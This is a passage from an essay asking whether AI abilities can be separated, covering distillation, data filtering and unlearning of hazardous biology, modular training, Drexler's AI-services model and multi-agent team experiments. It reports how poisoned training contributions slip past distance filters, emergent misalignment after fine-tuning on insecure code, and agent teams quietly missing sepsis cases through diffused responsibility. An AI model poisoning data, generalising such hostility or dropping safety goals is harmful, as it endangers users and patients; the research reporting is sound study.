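### Small models made from large ones

Distillation produces something closer to a true specialist. A developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher looks at a photograph and gives a probability of 90 per cent to "dog", 9 per cent to "wolf" and 1 per cent to "lorry". An ordinary training label says only "dog". The teacher's probabilities also tell the student that dogs look much more like wolves than like lorries, so it learns more from each picture. If the teacher's probabilities are *p*ᵢ and the student's are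 *q*ᵢ, training reduces

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. With language models, developers often have the teacher write thousands of worked answers and train the student on those.

The savings can be large. Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used a model with 540 billion weights to write explanations, then trained much smaller models on them for particular tasks. On one test, a student 700 times smaller, with 0.77 billion weights, outperformed the teacher. Such a student is cheap both to adapt and to run, so it avoids the main weakness of general models in the cost model. Barnett expected this kind of specialisation to survive, with a company compressing its translation model as far as possible but perhaps keeping a system that did a chief executive's job as general as it could.

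Although a distilled translator may do nothing but translate, its ability comes from a general model that learned from far more than translation. Distillation therefore supports the view that specialised systems will do much of the world's routine work, but not the view that general models are unnecessary. Without the general model, a company could keep using the specialised models it had already distilled, but would find new ones much harder to make.

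### The case for specialisation

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that specialised systems are safer, easier to control and economically valuable. They count a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. By this definition, a specialised system can still be very complicated inside, just as a company that sells one product still needs accountants and managers. They accept that narrow, repetitive work harms people, but note that algorithms don't get bored.

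Their main concern is security. General models learn from huge, mixed datasets, often from the web, in which malicious examples are hard to find. Large numbers of weights make the problem worse. Suppose a developer describes each honest contribution to training with 10,000 numbers that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical contribution then lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the average. An attacker can submit contributions that are also 100 units away but all in the same direction, and a filter that checks only distance will let them through. If they make up 1 per cent of the total, they move the average by about 1 unit in that direction. With one number instead of 10,000, contributions at a typical distance would move it by only about 0.01.

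El-Mhamdi and colleagues also appeal to the software engineering principle that each part of a system should have a narrow, well-defined job and only the access it needs. For example, SHA-256, a function that computers use to check whether data have changed, does one thing, and researchers have been able to study it for decades. Limiting a part's access also limits the damage an attacker can do by taking it over.

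This is a good argument for narrow permissions, but developers can also restrict a general model's access. A company can let one copy read invoices but not send email, and give another copy different permissions. A thousand specialised models from different suppliers would also each need a security review. But if most services rely on a few general models, an attack that works on one may work on many services at once, as Barnett feared. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that some tasks, including translation and drafting email, are extremely hard to specify precisely. For these tasks, a narrow system loses much of the advantage that makes SHA-256 trustworthy.

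The economic argument for specialised models starts with Adam Smith's pin factory, which divided pin-making into 18 operations, and David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a general model can review 10 contracts or answer 100 emails, while a small model can review 1 contract or answer 50 emails. The general model is better at both, but the small one is still useful. If the general model reviews contracts and the small one answers emails, together they finish 10 contracts and 50 emails in an hour, which would take the general model an hour and a half alone. This is a reason for systems to divide their work when computing power is scarce, but not a reason to make the contract reviewer unable to answer email. Ricardo's England could likewise specialise in cloth without losing the ability to make other goods.

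El-Mhamdi and colleagues also present a statistical argument against their own position, Stein's paradox. Suppose someone has to estimate ten unrelated quantities, each from a measurement with an expected squared error of 1. Taking each measurement as the estimate gives an expected total error of 10. A method that moves all ten estimates towards a fixed value, by an amount that depends on all the measurements, has a lower expected total error whatever the true quantities are. The expected total falls to 2 if all the quantities equal the fixed value, but barely falls if they are far from it. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of any one quantity may get worse.

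They reply that the paradox ignores the cost of computation and assumes that all the data are safe to combine. Both points are fair, and they suggest that specialists have the best chance with large numbers of cheap, repeated tasks and with data that are private or open to tampering. A narrow system also offers protection that permissions can't, because it lacks knowledge outside its task that an attacker could misuse. A general model that a company uses only for translation may still know how to break into computers, and an attacker who gets past its restrictions could use that knowledge.

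## Removing one ability from a trained model

If a model's abilities are only bundled together, a developer should be able to remove one without affecting the rest. If they share parts, removing one should weaken the others too, especially those closest to it. Researchers now run this test often, mainly because developers want models that lack dangerous knowledge or private data. The test is easier to run on models than on people. Neurologists who look for double dissociations have to wait for injuries, and they can't repeat a person's upbringing with different schooling.

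As with those injuries, removing an ability shows whether the others depend on it. It doesn't show whether the removed ability could work alone, which a seller of separate services would want to know.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The most direct method is to leave the subject out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text that excluded certain areas of biology that people could misuse. The stricter version of their filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a technical list, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A milder version passed some of these documents to a second program, which put the harmless ones back.

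On questions that didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance on the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, tested with questions on 53 academic subjects and everyday common sense. But the filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. The filter had removed stored facts but left the ability to read a technical passage and use it, which is partly why unrelated abilities did not suffer.

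Medicine is harder to separate because so much of it overlaps with biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed it from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biography could lose the sentence about its subject's illness and keep the rest. The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. An unfiltered model needed only about a seven-thousandth of the computation to match the largest filtered one at predicting medical text. The gap was narrower for smaller models.

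Small language models know little biology to begin with, so exam scores may miss a slight loss that would show up in how well a model predicts text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with and without the biology articles, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The model trained without them was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so learning biology had helped with these related subjects. It was better at predicting articles on culture, geography and history, because it spent more of its training on them.

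### Unlearning a subject afterwards

Filtering requires training a new model for each subject to be removed, whereas unlearning starts with a finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing each weight in the direction that increases the error on the unwanted text. The earlier formula for transfer applies with its sign reversed, so if a training step on one subject would lower the error on another, an unlearning step on the first raises it by about the same amount. The formula holds only for small steps from the same weights, and gradients change during training. Still, it suggests that unlearning should do the most damage to the subjects that benefited most from the unwanted one.

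According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard unlearning methods work on isolated facts, such as the biographies of invented authors, but when the target shares internal representations with neighbouring subjects, they damage those subjects too. Su, Shah and Le (*PreUnlearn*, 2026) measured how this damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made 100 sets of 50 passages, with each set on a single subject. They then had two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, unlearn one set at a time.

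The damage was greatest on the target passages, smaller on other passages about the same subject and smallest on unrelated subjects. This order held for both models and all three unlearning methods. The table shows how gradient ascent affected the larger model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Questions about | Correct before | Correct after | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
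| The target passages | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Other passages on the same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Unrelated subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

With gradient ascent, performance on unrelated subjects fell nearly a third as much as performance on the target, even though most of the target knowledge remained. Gradient ascent is a crude method that does nothing to protect the rest of the model, so this is weaker evidence of shared parts than it looks. The other two methods did much less damage to everything, including the target.

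In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the text and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model, to separate its effect from that of the method. They trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million weights. The share of training during which biology articles could change only a small set of weights ranged from none to all across the models. As a result, the models differed in how distinct their internal representations of biology were from those of other subjects.

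Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology. Under two of the three unlearning methods, the models with the most distinct representations lost about a quarter as much in other subjects as the ordinary model did for the same amount of biology forgotten. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and the results overlapped. The change in training may also have altered other properties of the models. Still, biology was easier to remove from some models than from others, so the difficulty of removing it depends partly on how developers train a network and not only on how biology relates to other subjects.

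Some removed knowledge returns after further training, and it tends to return sooner after unlearning than after data filtering. In those cases, unlearning had mostly made the knowledge harder to access. An operation that leaves other subjects unharmed may therefore also have left much of the target knowledge in place, so it is poor evidence that the ability was removed cleanly.

A related approach is to look for the parts of the network that an ability depends on and switch them off. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this can work with attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. This shows that the ability depends on those parts, but not that they would be enough on their own.

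### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

A developer can also choose, before training, the part of a model that will store a subject, then delete that part afterward. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked some of these changes so that examples about one subject mainly altered a chosen region of the network. They tried this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to hold what the model learned from words in the forest stories, deleted those neurons after training and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. The model became worse at forest stories, but also somewhat worse at the rest.

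When Cloud and colleagues directed what a larger model learned about the word "California" to a single number in its internal state, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became linked to that number, although nobody had directed them there. This helps a developer who has failed to label all the unwanted text, because what the model learns from the unlabelled examples tends to go to the same place. But a deletion can also remove more than the developer intended.

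Shilov and colleagues improved the method with two rules. Text on the unwanted subject may change only the weights set aside for it. The developer also switches those weights off during training on some of the other text, so that the model learns to work without them. They first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights trained on stories in English and Spanish. When 1 per cent of the Spanish text was not labelled, the model ended up nearly as bad at Spanish as one trained on none. Its English was about as good as a model trained on filtered data had reached four-fifths of the way through its training.

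The researchers then confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other units in each layer of their Wikipedia model. After they deleted these, the model's general knowledge was about what ordinary training would have given with 5 per cent less computation. Its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment suffered more than when they left only the biology articles out of training, but less than when they also left out articles on those three subjects.

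In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model has a large core that is always active and a small module for each special subject. Training on text about a special subject always changes that subject's module and sometimes the core. Switching off a module after training removes the model's ability in that subject.

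The first test used a model with 26 million weights and children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, had their own modules. Each version's score is the share of a normal model's training needed to predict stories equally well. A score of 0.5 means that the version does as well as a normal model halfway through training.

| Method | The 44 other topics | Special topics kept | Special topics removed |
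|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on filtered text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| One model with a core and removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Modules of equal size without a large core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The removable modules did almost as well as separate models trained for each combination, with a fifth of the computation. But the "removed" column shows that removing an ability took little away. A model trained without stories about aliens still predicted such stories as well as a normal model that was more than three-quarters of the way through training, because it could learn most of what it needed from the other stories.

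The last row is more directly relevant to the bundle argument. Without a large core, each module had to learn basic English from its own small supply of stories, and the resulting model was bad at everything. So the topics depended on the core, even though they were easy to remove from it.

Roland and colleagues also measured how separation affects the model's performance. When training on special topics could never change the core, the model scored 0.90 on other stories and 0.88 on the special topics it kept. When it could always change the core, those scores rose to 0.97 and 1.04, but the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Sharing the core made the model better at the topics it kept but made the others harder to remove. A developer who wants separable abilities therefore has to give up some of the benefit of learning them together, at least in a model this small.

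The method also worked on real subjects. In a model with 800 million weights, the modules held knowledge of the programming language Lisp and three scientific fields. Switching off a module had about the same effect as never training the model on that subject. Removal became more thorough as models grew, up to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's skill in any subject is mostly general knowledge of language, which it can learn from other text, while a larger model also learns what is specific to the subject. If so, specialist knowledge may be easier to separate in the largest models than in the ones tested. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily.

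### Adding and dropping modules trained on separate data

These methods all need one developer with access to all the text. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) let different organisations train parts of a model on data they keep to themselves. The researchers began with a public model with 7 billion weights. For each of seven private collections, such as news, mathematics or computer code, they trained an extra expert next to a frozen copy of the public model, so that the expert learned to work with it. They then joined the public model and the experts into one mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion weights.

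An organisation can withdraw its data from the model by removing the expert trained on it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. This is close to what the bundle argument predicts, since independent teams made the parts and anyone can take one out.

On average, the parts scored much lower alone than joined. When the researchers trained the whole public model further on news only, its score on news writing rose slightly, from 76 to 78, but its score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 56 to 36. None of the seven models made this way matched the public model's average of 42.4 across all the tests, while the joined model averaged 52.4.

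The experts also have to learn to work with the public model. In a smaller experiment with three private collections, the joined model averaged 46.7. A version whose experts had not learned this averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

Training a model for separability seems to matter more than building it from parts that look separate. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion weights so that all the words in a document draw on the same pool of experts. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard model of the same design.

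Separate modules can also keep training in one ability from damaging another. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that in the usual sequence of training, later work on mathematics and code can weaken a model's safe behaviour. The researchers avoided this by training a separate expert for each area, but they still had to adapt some of the layers that all the experts share.

### Changes that spread beyond their subject

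Traits such as honesty affect what a model does in every subject, and they are harder to confine than abilities that are largely knowledge, such as biology and Spanish. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that showed only an assistant writing computer code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

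The flawed code alone doesn't explain this, because training on insecure code did not have the same broad effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. Apparently the model had learned something about what sort of assistant it was, and that applied everywhere. This somewhat supports Barnett's worry that a flaw in one general model could reach every service based on it.

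Good behaviour can spread too, but it doesn't always. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a different task from facing the choice. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. So traits are not simply entangled or independent, and the same test score can come from a change that affects the whole model or from one that barely extends beyond the test.

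### Removing an ability and restricting it

Developers can also leave an ability in the model and control who may use it. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

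Both services have advanced cybersecurity ability, and the safeguards determine who can use it. Because the services differ in what they will do, a customer might conclude that Anthropic had built one system with the ability and another without it. The existence of many different AI services is therefore weak evidence that the abilities behind them are separate, or that anyone could have built one ability without the others.

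Restriction avoids the damage that removal can do to neighbouring subjects, but it works only as long as the safeguards hold. Roland and colleagues propose their modules as an alternative. A single training run with four modules, each switched on or off, would give 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model, and the versions for the general public would lack the restricted knowledge instead of withholding it. Roland and colleagues expect this to take considerable engineering effort, and they haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant.

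## Building general capability out of separate services

A developer who can't cut a general model into useful pieces could instead build separate services and join them, as Drexler proposed.

### Drexler's model

Drexler starts with AI research, which he treats as a collection of tasks rather than the work of one inventive mind. Researchers choose the structure of a network, tune the settings that control its training, run tests and compare the results. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, and had begun to do so by 2018. Drexler recalls a senior person at DeepMind telling him that one laborious part of the work would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper on a method that chose training settings automatically and got better results than people did.

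Once developers have automated a task, they can offer it as a service to other people and programs, and some of these services can help build new ones. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients' letters by urgency. One service works out what the hospital needs and asks about anything unclear. A second suggests a design, a third trains and tests the sorter, and a fourth monitors it and arranges upgrades. The finished sorter can't develop other programs, but it doesn't need to, because the services that built it remain available for the next request.

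Each new service extends the collection to another task that people want done, and some services make the next one easier to build. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. No single system has to be general, because the collection can do almost anything and can add whatever is missing.

Large projects need orchestration, which means dividing a job among several models or agents and combining their results. In his later essays, Drexler describes workflows in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and further models carry out the steps. In an early version from his 2018 talk, planning services would offer a military commander several options, each with a different balance between the effect on the enemy, the danger to civilians and the reaction abroad, and the commander would pick one.

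Coding agents already orchestrate work much as Drexler described, though on a small scale, by creating temporary helpers called sub-agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) counted an average of about 7 sub-agents per easy task and 16 per hard one. But these helpers are often general-purpose models rather than the narrow services in his account. *Delegent* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hands much of its routine work to a frontier model, one of the most capable available.

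The service that develops other services is the hardest to keep narrow. To handle requests that nobody foresaw, it would need to know something about nearly every field, much like the people who designed both aircraft and submarines. Drexler would also divide this service into smaller ones, so his model depends on how finely such work can be divided.

### Tasks that don't divide

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler over several months and set out his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His first objection is that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. He gave the example of writing the comments, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. He had formed this impression from conversations and essays, it drew on much of his background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how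 one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related problem in his *Book Review* of Drexler's report. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples for a system to learn from. People handle them with common sense, which comes from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler's answer is that a system with broad knowledge that reasons across many fields can still provide a service. His example is a translator that improves the more it knows about history, chemistry and human motives.

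This answer fits Drexler's definition, which limits a service's task, time and resources but not its knowledge. But it weakens the comparison with machines, which Alexander illustrates with the car, the crane and the gun. Building a car factory completes little of the work of making a crane, whereas a developer who has built a translator that understands chemistry has already built much of a chemistry tutor.

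In Drexler's model, each service performs a known task, and people can follow what passes between services. Ngo's second objection is that this is likely to make the whole less capable, because systems that learn their own internal divisions usually outperform systems that people have divided up by hand. For example, a speech translator could consist of three services that turn speech into text, translate the text and read out the result. If someone says "great" sarcastically, the first service loses the sarcasm, but a single system trained on the whole job can learn to preserve it. Such a system may still contain modules, but they needn't correspond to any task people could name.

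Checking the connections between services also takes time. The blogger Peter McCluskey, whom Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, considered a project to cure cancer in which people approve each smaller goal. He thought the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months. The delay may be worth accepting for safety, but it gives a less careful competitor an advantage.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put part of the argument about connections into mathematics. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* the messages that a team passes on instead. If the messages are based only on *C*, then

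*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has *C* could write the messages, but the messages may leave out something that matters. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as the team.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in a row, giving single agents and teams the same total budget for reasoning. Single agents came first or were statistically tied with the best team at every budget except the smallest, which left almost no room to reason. But models use very long or cluttered texts imperfectly, so a good summary can sometimes help more than the full text. The inequality counts against dividing one agent's work among several that pass messages, but it doesn't apply to a specialist that contributes knowledge the single agent never had.

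### How large the services will be

Ngo's third objection is that services will merge. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services also need the same faculties, it will be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system. This has largely happened with language. As Barnett pointed out, developers now adapt one trained model to many jobs.

Hanson, an economist, calls this a question of how "lumpy" AI services will be. A lump is a set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if they were split among several services. He compares fears of one dominant AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would produce a few giant monopolies. Economists have studied why this mostly didn't happen. Firms tend to make things themselves when doing so requires close coordination with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract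 for them, and to buy the rest. A restaurant, for example, cooks its own food but buys its electricity.

This comparison is a useful test for AI services, but it doesn't always favour small ones. A petrol station sells snacks because it has already paid for the building and the cashier. A general-purpose model has a similar but much larger advantage, because all its uses share the cost of training.

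The size of firms is also weak evidence about the minds they use. A thousand AI companies could each sell one narrow service while all relying on the same three models. So Hanson may be right that no single company will supply everything, and Ngo may also be right that the underlying abilities will merge.

Hanson also quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected comprehensive services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, and expected a single general system to outperform them later. But general-purpose models arrived before specialised services covered most kinds of work. Hanson's best remaining point is that it is a great exaggeration to infer from the success of machine learning that much larger systems will have little internal structure. Today's coding agents, which use planners and helpers, are evidence for his view.

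Even a system divided into many narrow services may need one large, general component. Ngo argues that combining services to do an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world. This is close to Fodor's problem of what decides which mental module should receive each piece of information. A marketplace of services could distribute these decisions, but someone or something would still have to recognise that a customer's vague complaint is a job for the tax service.

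### The arithmetic of joining parts

Suppose a project takes 20 steps and a service performs each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, the chance of success is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Now add a checker that catches four errors in five, and suppose the service then corrects them. The error rate falls from 2 per cent per step to 0.4 per cent, and the chance of success becomes

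0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. The second also assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. But a checker that is a copy of the model that did the work may get some of the same things wrong. The last column of the table assumes that the checker can't detect half of the errors and catches four in five of the rest.

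| Steps | No checker | Independent checker | Checker with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 20 | 67% | 92% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% | 30% |

Dependence between steps can also help. If all the errors come from misunderstanding the same 2 per cent of projects, the other 98 per cent succeed, however many steps they take. But some errors arise from a mismatch between steps, even when each service follows its instructions perfectly. One service may design a part in inches while another builds the machine in centimetres.

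A single general agent also has to get 20 steps right, so multiplying the chances of success at each step doesn't by itself favour it over a chain of services. It can draw on what it did at step 3 when it reaches step 12, but it may repeat the same misunderstanding throughout.

Adding more checkers helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* equally good estimates have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is only as accurate as

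*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 estimates are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than 2. At 0.2, the limit is 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar ceiling when language models debated answers in groups of up to 30. Its title refers to a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling. Mixing models from three different families raised the ceiling, because models from the same family agreed with each other more often.

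### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Some teams had a coordinator, some let all the agents talk to each other, some did both, and some collected the work of agents that never communicated. Each team had the same limit on its total number of steps as a single agent. The table shows average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes that the paper reports.

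| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The financial tasks divide well. One agent can study news and regulation, a second can read company filings, a third can look at operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. In *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent did anything useful, because the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

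Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The models were from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones succeed much more often, so teams may now help less on these tasks, though they could still help on harder ones.

The paper also reports that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose agents didn't communicate and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the teams' failure rates, which were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. The difference between the two figures still suggests that a coordinator that checks results before combining them prevents some of this extra work.

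In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a harder test. In each of 200 tasks, the agents could run a program but not read its code, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. Teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much.

Helpers were most useful for planning. A lead agent that had helpers explore the original program, then wrote and tested the new one itself, did as well as a team that shared out every stage, at half the cost. With a strong lead and cheaper, weak models as planners, a team got nearly half the benefit of an all-strong team for 14 per cent of the additional cost. When the weak models wrote code instead, the team did worse than the strong model working alone. On a second test, which supplied the program's layout in advance, helpers were most useful for writing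 code.

This supports division by function, since exploring and planning are parts of almost every programming job. It also supports Ngo's point about the coordinator, because teams with the same weak helpers did much better with a stronger lead. A middling lead with weak helpers scored about 10 per cent lower than the strongest model on its own.

*Delegent* found that a frontier model could pass routine work to a small model on the user's own computer. This cut spending on the frontier model to about a third of what it had been on programming tasks, and to 41 per cent on searches, with no loss in performance. The method worked even with a small model of 2 billion weights, as long as the frontier model still did the main coding tasks. Cheap services can therefore do a large share of the work without replacing the general model that assigns it.

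### Copies of one model and different specialists

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that comes to 880,000 hours, or about a century. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.)

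The project's 10,000 workers were agents running on OpenAI's model, not separately designed specialists. Copies of a general model can divide a job among themselves and then swap roles, which a chess program and a translator can't do. The result shows how much a general model can gain from division of labour, but it is weak evidence that narrow systems could have done the same.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested ways to organise such copies. They gave a general-purpose model with 27 billion weights 12 long tasks, including writing a formal proof and speeding up code for AI chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program could score every attempt. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes in a forum, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where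 the researchers tried one. On the formal proof, the best of the 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best team scored 55.

The advantage of several medium-sized teams follows from simple statistics. If scores have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected best of *N* attempts is

μ + *a*σ

where *a* depends on *N*. It is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Working together raises the average, and having several teams still gives some benefit from luck. A single large team gets only one attempt, and its members tend to settle on the same approach.

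Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which one agent, the manager, assigned the work and the others couldn't talk to each other. On one task, the best of ten such teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams with a forum. The workers had to wait for the manager and learned of each other's discoveries only through it. Kim and colleagues' coordinators did much better on financial analysis, where the parts of the job were clear from the start. A manager seems to help when someone can divide the work in advance, and to hinder when the workers have to discover what needs to be done.

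There is less research on teams of true specialists. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared specialised and general models of similar designs and found that the specialists typically did no better in their own fields. A team of such specialists would gain little from sending each question to the right member. This doesn't apply to systems such as chess engines, which have abilities a language model lacks.

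Most studies of mixed teams combine different general-purpose models, so they test the value of variety more than that of specialisation. In *AgentFugue* (2026), four different models shared notes on long tasks, and all four benefited, including the strongest. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams coordinated worse than teams of copies of a single model, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but most did better on the parts of the task that didn't need coordination. Different models bring different ideas, but they may also communicate differently, which would make their work harder to combine.

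*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation which suggests that the best mix of the two depends on the task. The agents were simple search programs, and a "specialist" could interpret the actions of only a few others. Groups of generalists did better when agents had to coordinate their decisions. When agents had conflicting aims and had to negotiate, groups of specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better. The simulation left out differences in skill, so it is evidence only about communication, but it lends some support to the idea that a collection of specialists benefits from a few members with broader understanding.

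### Responsibility for the whole

A collection of services can also go wrong even when every part works as intended. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

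The two goals conflict. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice, and whether a team would choose differently from a single agent.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of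 its copies will behave.

Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the effect psychologists see in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. They explained the gap on the news task less well.

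Reviewers who examined each programmer's work made no reliable difference to safety, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. The checker in the reliability calculation is too simple, because twenty well-checked steps can still produce a dangerous program if no agent has the job of checking the result.

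Orchestration can include such a job, so designers can reduce this problem. But the agent in charge has to understand every part well enough to see how the parts interact. All the agents in this experiment could do that because they were copies of a general model. A narrow service that only formats patient records could not do that job.

### Whole jobs

Paid work also tests whether separate abilities combine into general capability. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, although models could already do many of the individual tasks involved. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 per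 cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

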